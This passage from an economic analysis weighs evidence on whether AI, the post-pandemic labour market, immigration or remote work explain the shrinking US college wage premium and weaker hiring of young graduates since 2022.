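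The timing is also odd for an AI effect, which would be more convincing if it had built up gradually. The largest fall, 0.91 log points, came in the first 12 months after ChatGPT's release, when few employers had reorganised any work around it, and the fall did not grow steadily in later years. The return to schooling in exposed occupations probably fell, but anything from a small change to about 0.9 log points is plausible.

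### Competition for low-paid workers

Much of the remaining fall in the premium may come from the unusual labour market after the pandemic. *The Unexpected Compression* (Autor, Dube and McGrew, 2023) found that real hourly pay at the 10th percentile, the level below which a tenth of workers earn, rose by 7.8 percent between January 2020 and June 2023. According to *Pandemic-Related Shifts in Low Wage Labor Markets*, an NBER summary of their work, real pay up to September 2022 fell by 0.7 percent at the median and by 2.7 percent at the 90th percentile. The gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles narrowed by 8.6 log points, reversing almost a third of its widening over the previous four decades.

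Their explanation is that employers had to compete harder for workers. Normally an employer can pay somewhat less than its rivals because changing jobs takes time and effort. When vacancies are plentiful, low-paid workers leave for better-paid jobs, and employers have to raise pay to keep or replace them. Three findings fit this account:

- Pay gaps narrowed most in the states with the tightest labour markets.
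- The gains went mainly to people who changed jobs, especially young workers without a college education.
- The gaps narrowed in states with only the federal minimum wage as well as in those with higher ones, so minimum wages were not the main cause.

White-collar workers later experienced the reverse, with fewer moves and weaker pay. Both changes would narrow the premium.

In 2023, economists at the San Francisco Fed also reported that the premium had fallen notably since the pandemic. They attributed the fall to faster pay growth among high school graduates rather than slower growth among college graduates, in a passage quoted by The Dangerous Economist (2023).

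Competition for low-paid workers could explain a good part of the fall in the premium in 2023 but hardly any of a continuing fall in 2025 and 2026. When they revised their paper in 2024, Autor and his co-authors thought that labour markets had loosened since 2022 and that the narrowing of pay gaps had largely stopped. Dube's *The Wage Compression that Persisted* updates the figures to November 2025 and finds that low-paid workers had kept most of their gains, but that real pay at the 10th percentile barely grew in 2025. Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín start counting in 2022, near the end of the narrowing. Autor and his co-authors also attribute most of the narrowing from 2015 to 2023 to smaller pay gaps between people of the same age and education, which do not change the premium.

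### Immigration and weaker demand before AI

Less immigration could also lower the premium if most of the people who stop coming have no degree. Katz lists immigration with education among the forces that determine the supply of skills. If the supply of non-graduate labour in 2026 were 2 percent smaller than it would otherwise have been, the premium would be 1.2 log points lower with σ at 1.6 and 0.3 lower with σ at 6. Immigration to the United States was unusually high from 2022 to 2024 and fell sharply in 2025, so any such effect came late in the period. As long as the survey counts immigrants properly, the effect also cannot explain the fall in demand that Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín infer, because in their accounting a smaller non-graduate workforce raises the relative supply of graduates and does not change demand.

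Demand for graduates was already growing slowly before AI, but that explains a flat premium better than a falling one. Bengali and colleagues estimate that between 1997 and 2023, demand growth raised the premium by 0.5 log points a year, while each log point of growth in the relative supply of graduates lowered it by 0.17. At those rates, relative supply would have to grow by more than 10 log points a year, several times its actual pace, for the premium to fall by 1.3 log points a year. Something new must have happened after 2022, or the elasticity of substitution must be much lower than they estimate.

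### Why the pay surveys disagree

The annual version of the Current Population Survey does not show the narrowing. Bengali and colleagues used it and found that the premium rose slightly between the pandemic and 2023. Katz, whose recent figures also come from it, found the premium flat. The sources differ in both whom they count and how they measure pay.

| | Annual earnings, Bengali and colleagues | Hourly pay, Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín |
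|---|---|---|
| Pay | Last calendar year's earnings divided by weeks worked | Hourly pay at the time of the survey |
| Workers | Full-time, aged 25 to 64 | Aged 16 to 64 |
| Graduates | Exactly a bachelor's degree | Bachelor's degree or more |
| Comparison group | Exactly a high school diploma | Everyone without a degree |
| Latest year | 2023 | 2026 |

Pay rose fastest after the pandemic for young workers without a college education. The annual comparison by Bengali and colleagues leaves out many of them because it excludes people under 25, part-time workers and people who did not finish high school. The hourly comparison includes all three groups.

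Weekly pay also depends on hours. Suppose non-graduates' hourly pay rises by 5 percent and their working week shrinks from 42 hours to 40, while graduates' hourly pay and hours stay the same. The hourly premium falls by 4.9 log points, but the weekly premium does not change, because non-graduates earn the same each week as before (1.05 × 40 = 42).

Respondents to the annual survey also have to remember a whole year's earnings and the number of weeks they worked, which may blur changes within the year. Still, the survey suggests that the narrowing up to 2023 was concentrated among young and low-paid workers and did not clearly extend to full-time workers in mid-career. It provides little evidence about AI, because its figures overlap with the four-year fall in the hourly data only from 2022 to 2023.

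## Hiring of new graduates since 2022

Firms that want fewer graduates usually stop recruiting before they cut pay or lay people off, so weak demand should show up first among people looking for their first job. The graduate premium reflects such a change late because it compares only the pay of people who have jobs. It leaves out new graduates who are out of work and counts those working in shops as low-paid graduates.

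A bad start in the job market also lowers later pay. Oreopoulos, von Wachter and Heisz found in *The Short- and Long-Term Career Effects of Graduating in a Recession* (2012) that Canadian graduates who left university in a recession earned less for about ten years. They began at lower-paying employers and recovered partly by moving to better ones. Economists disagree about whether American graduates have had a similarly bad start since 2022, and whether AI is the reason.

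### Payroll records

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP to follow a fixed set of firms, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in total, from January 2021 to June 2026. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11 percent in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew about 10 percent in the rest. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than it would have been had it kept pace with the rest. The shortfall was 15 percent a year earlier.

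Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4 percent. Young workers in exposed jobs are no more likely to leave or lose them than before, so the gap comes from reduced hiring. The gap is concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, and young workers' employment did not fall where people mostly use it as a helper.

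Base salaries hardly diverged, and starting pay for young recruits had no obvious link to AI exposure. Azar and colleagues, however, found a fall in junior starting pay in Revelio's data. ADP records actual salaries but leaves out bonuses and shares, while Revelio partly estimates starting pay. The drop in the number of young recruits is therefore better established than a drop in their pay.

The size of the employment gap depends heavily on the sample. ADP's clients are larger than the average firm and employ more people in exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using the American Community Survey, a large government household survey.

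| Industries | ADP payrolls | Household survey |
|---|---|---|
| All | −13.2 | −2.2 |
| Professional, information and financial services | −23.1 | −21.3 |
| Education, health and public administration | −7.4 | +24.5 |

*Change in employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed, 2022–2024, in percentage points.*

The decline in office industries is therefore probably real, but the national figure could be far smaller than 19 percent. The Census Bureau also changed the survey's population weights in 2024, which explains some of the discrepancy.

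*You're (not) Hired*, a Census Bureau paper by Tucker, also finds a fall in employers' official records. Hiring of 22- to 24-year-olds in the industries most exposed to AI dropped immediately after ChatGPT appeared. Over ten quarters, employment of this age group in those industries fell by 12 percent, while employment in less exposed industries held steady. The hiring rate, or hires per young employee, had largely recovered by early 2025, but only because there were fewer young employees. A firm that used to recruit 40 people a year for every 100 young employees has about the same hiring rate if it now recruits 35 for every 88.

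Small businesses show a similar pattern. According to Gusto (2026), a payroll company that serves them, the number of 22- to 28-year-olds in highly exposed jobs fell between January 2023 and November 2025, while the number of older workers in the same jobs rose.

### Graduates of exposed majors

Payroll data show who holds a job in an occupation, but not what happened to people who failed to get one. Orr, Tucker and Warren (2026) addressed this in *Graduating Into Disruption* by linking university records to earnings records. They scored each major's exposure to AI by the occupations its graduates used to enter, so AI's later effects on those jobs could not change the scores. They then sorted the majors into ten groups by exposure and compared successive graduating classes.

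For graduates of the tenth of majors most exposed to AI, the chance of having a job in the quarter after graduation fell by five percentage points after ChatGPT's release, and initial earnings fell by 13 percent. Gioino (2026), in *College grads shut out of AI-exposed majors since 2022*, notes that economists would expect about the same earnings loss from graduating into a severe recession. About half of the earnings loss came from lower earnings within the industries that hired these graduates, and the other half from a shift towards lower-paying industries, mainly restaurants and shops.

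The gaps shrink as graduates gain experience, and those who entered the job market after ChatGPT's release change jobs more often, much like Canadians who graduated into recessions. But the most exposed graduates had not fully caught up by the end of the data. Although computing degrees have lost value, McClure (2026) points out in *Graduation Disruption* that computing graduates still earn more than most others early in their careers.

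AI may not have caused the whole loss. Hill (2026), in *A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market*, notes that earnings in the most exposed group had weakened before ChatGPT was released. Many of these majors lead to jobs in the technology industry, which had begun to cut back before late 2022.

Students were slow to respond to the downturn in hiring. According to Gioino, computer science enrolment fell by 8.4 percent in the year to spring 2026, about three years after the downturn began.

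### Firms that adopt AI

A more direct approach is to compare firms that use AI with firms that do not. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) does this using the LinkedIn profiles of about 65 million workers at more than 280,000 American firms. It counts a firm as an adopter if the firm has advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work. The 10,433 firms that had done so by March 2025 made up only 3.7 percent of the sample but employed about 16 percent of its workers.

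Junior employment moved in parallel at firms that adopted AI and at other firms from 2015 to 2022. It then fell at the adopters, by about 9 percent relative to the other firms after six quarters, while senior employment continued on its earlier path. Slower hiring explains most of the fall. The adopters also listed AI-exposed tasks less often in advertisements for junior jobs, which is consistent with AI having taken over those tasks. Junior employment fell most among graduates of mid-ranked universities and less among those from the most and least prestigious ones.

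If adopters cut junior jobs by 9 percent and other firms changed nothing, total junior employment would fall by about 1.4 percent (0.16 × 9). It would fall by less if other firms hired some of the people the adopters turned away, because part of the 9 percent gap would then reflect extra hiring at those firms.

The decline's early start is puzzling, because few firms could have automated much work by early 2023. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms stopped recruiting for jobs they expected AI to take over soon, since not hiring people is cheaper than dismissing them later. They cannot test this directly. If they are right and firms expected too much too early, part of the decline could reverse. The decline could also deepen, because AI in 2026 can do far more than it could when those firms made their decisions.

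### Unemployment among new graduates

If many firms had stopped hiring new graduates, unemployment in that group should have risen. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for a rise in Current Population Survey data through August 2026 on people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and had left education. They compared the summer of 2026 with earlier summers because unemployment in this group is nearly two percentage points higher in summer than in the rest of the year, as most people graduate in spring.

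Researchers found no spike in new graduates' unemployment and no significant rise relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Official unemployment excludes people who want a job but have not looked for one in the past four weeks. Counting them adds nearly two percentage points to new graduates' unemployment rate, but the increase in 2026 was still not statistically significant.

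Fairlie and Wu's results are good evidence against a sudden collapse in new graduates' prospects in 2026, but weaker evidence against a decline that started earlier. They compared 2026 with the four previous years because the pandemic distorts earlier data, and three of those four summers came after ChatGPT's release. If prospects worsened in 2023 and stayed bad, the summer of 2026 would look normal.

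The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* compares young graduates with young people who have no degree. On a scale where the average occupation scores 0, AI exposure averages 1.00 for young graduates' jobs and −0.61 for young non-graduates' jobs. Yet unemployment rose by similar amounts in both groups over the previous two to three years, so the institute concludes that AI is probably not driving the weakness in the job market. It adds that 85 percent of young graduates work in the four occupational groups that have grown most since 2023. But groups this broad hide differences between occupations, since "professional and related" includes both nurses and programmers.

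In a talk recorded in the Cleveland Fed's *College Degrees and the Labor Market* (2026), the economist Barış Kaymak explained that bad labour markets usually hurt high school graduates more than college graduates. If unemployment has risen equally for both groups this time, something has hurt college graduates more than an ordinary slowdown would, though it need not be AI.

*No Country for Young Grads*, a 2025 report by the Burning Glass Institute, a job-market research group, described graduates' prospects as deteriorating rapidly while non-graduates had a "stable" job market, according to The College Fix. *Reality Slaps College Graduates In The Face* (Welborn, 2026), an opinion piece that draws on the institute's work, contrasts struggling graduates with thriving workers who have no degree. The Economic Policy Institute's figures do not support that contrast among the young, but it may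 hold for older non-graduates, whose unemployment is much lower. The Burning Glass Institute blames leaner staffing and a growing glut of graduates as well as AI.

### Graduates' fading advantage in finding work

Graduates' advantage in the job market was shrinking long before 2022. Kaymak and Alexander Cline separately measured the monthly rates at which people aged 22 to 27 enter and leave unemployment.

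| | Enter, 1976–2000 | Enter, 2024–25 | Leave, 1976–2000 | Leave, 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High school graduates | 3.9% | 3.9% | 41% | 41% |
| College graduates | 1.8% | 1.8% | 47% | 37% |

Graduates are no more likely to become unemployed than they used to be, but they stay unemployed for longer because they find jobs more slowly. When the two flows balance, the unemployment rate is roughly:

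entry rate / (entry rate + exit rate)

For college graduates this gives 3.7 percent in the earlier period and 4.6 percent now. The figure for high school graduates is 8.7 percent in both periods, so the gap narrows from 5.0 points to 4.1. The actual gap reached a record low of about 2.5 points in the summer of 2025, but that covers a single season, while the rates in the table are two-year averages.

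Graduates' job-finding rate began to fall around 2000 and had converged with that of non-graduates by about the pandemic. Kaymak concludes that AI cannot explain a 20-year trend, although it may have sped it up. Cline and Kaymak (Cleveland Fed, 2025) link the trend to technology that no longer favours graduates, which fits the slower growth in demand for graduates that Bengali and colleagues found.

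The most quoted statistic, that new graduates now have higher unemployment than the average worker, is weak evidence about AI. Olson (2026), in *New U.S. college grads now have higher unemployment than the average worker*, dates the reversal to early 2019. The statistic also compares people at the start of their careers with a workforce that is mostly much older. InContext's *What's behind the decreasing college graduate unemployment advantage?* notes that the unemployment gap between young graduates and non-graduates probably narrowed in part because young non-graduates left the labour force, since people who stop looking for work no longer count as unemployed.

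### Interest rates, over-hiring and remote work

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released. According to The Economist, Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet, two economists at Google, found that job advertisements in occupations exposed to AI fell as sharply for senior workers as for junior ones, and that the decline began before ChatGPT's release.

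A general slump in hiring could produce much of the Stanford pattern even if firms had no preference for experienced staff. In occupations that people enter after university, nearly everyone aged 22 to 25 is a recent recruit. If firms recruit 20 percent fewer people at every level, that age group shrinks by almost 20 percent within four years, while the number of 45-year-olds barely changes because most of them already have jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that they found a similar gap among 18- to 21-year-olds and in jobs that do not require a degree, where workers start younger.

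They also tested several rival causes by adjusting for differences between occupations.

| Adjustment | Gap for ages 22–25 | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | 3.6 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | 4.1 |
| Share of advertisements offering remote work | −15.2 | 4.6 |
| Share of graduates in the occupation | −9.1 | 5.3 |
| All three | −8.0 | 5.7 |

*Employment growth in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed, November 2022 to June 2026, in percentage points.*

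Interest rates make almost no difference here. But the measure is based on rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may miss how higher rates affected software firms. Still, the shortfall kept widening after rates had peaked and begun to fall, and Hosseini and Lichtinger found that junior employment responded to rate changes no differently at AI adopters than at other firms.

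Over-hiring during the pandemic explains the early part of the decline. Young workers' employment in exposed occupations rose about 13 points relative to other occupations by mid-2020 and then fell about 30. The first 13 points of the fall reversed that rise, and by November 2022 the gap was back to its 2018–2019 level. The other 17 came later, so they were not a reversal of the boom. Excluding computing occupations or technology firms hardly changes the result. Over-hiring is a bigger concern for the two Census Bureau papers, because their most exposed industries and majors are heavily weighted towards software.

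Remote work is harder to dismiss as a cause of weaker junior hiring. Lambert and Schindler's *The Broken Ladder* (2026) found that the link between AI exposure and weaker junior hiring shrinks considerably after accounting for working from home. IBISWorld's *More Degrees, Tougher Odds* gives the usual reasoning, that remote work makes beginners costlier to supervise and limits what they learn on the job. Fairlie and Wu also found some evidence that new graduates' unemployment in 2026 was higher in occupations that offer more remote work.

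When Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied Lambert and Schindler's method to payroll data, AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires. They also found slower growth in exposed jobs that people cannot do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. The two teams used different data and defined "junior" differently, one by role and the other by age, so neither result refutes the other. The effects of remote work and AI may also overlap, since firms that went remote were later more likely to adopt AI.

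Adjusting for education narrows the gap most, by half. Occupations exposed to AI employ many graduates, so economists can't easily separate the effect of AI from a general fall in demand for young graduates. In occupations where more than 70 percent of workers have degrees, young people's employment has fallen whether or not the work is highly exposed. In occupations where fewer than 30 percent have degrees, it has fallen in the most exposed jobs and grown in the least exposed. AI may therefore be shutting young non-graduates out of clerical and customer service work too, which would tend to hold up the wage premium.

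### How the studies fit together

The results conflict less once it is clear whom each team studied and what it compared them with.

| Study | People | Outcome | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Aged 22–25, any education | Employment in an occupation | Same age, less exposed occupations |
| Tucker | Aged 22–24, any education | Hiring and employment in an industry | Same age, less exposed industries |
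| Orr and colleagues | New bachelor's graduates | Having a job; earnings | Graduates of less exposed majors |
| Hosseini and Lichtinger | Junior staff, any education | Employment at a firm | Firms that had not adopted AI |
| Fairlie and Wu | Bachelor's graduates aged 22–25 | Unemployment | Earlier summers, older graduates, young non-graduates |
| Economic Policy Institute | Bachelor's graduates aged 22–27 | Unemployment | Young non-graduates |
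| Cleveland Fed | College graduates aged 22–27 | Speed of finding a job | High school graduates |

A gap between exposed and unexposed work can open with little change in the average. In the payroll data, the exposed occupations employed 57 percent of 22- to 25-year-olds in 2022, so an 11 percent fall there and a 10 percent rise elsewhere lower total employment in the age group by only about 2 percent. A computing graduate who takes a restaurant job widens the earnings gap that Orr and colleagues measured but isn't counted as unemployed.

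Small effects on narrow groups are also hard to detect in a national survey. If the most exposed majors account for a tenth of new graduates, a five-point drop in their employment rate lowers the rate for all new graduates by half a point. That is less than the sampling error alone in a survey that reached 1,500 recent graduates in a month, which would be about 0.7 points.

These losses can account for only a small part of the recent fall in the premium. A 13 percent loss for a tenth of new graduates lowers average pay for the whole class by about 1.3 percent. The classes that have graduated since 2022 make up roughly a tenth of working graduates, so average graduate pay falls by little more than 0.1 percent, while the premium fell by 5.1 log points. If 13 percent losses spread to every major and lasted, ten years of new classes would lower average graduate pay by about 3 percent.
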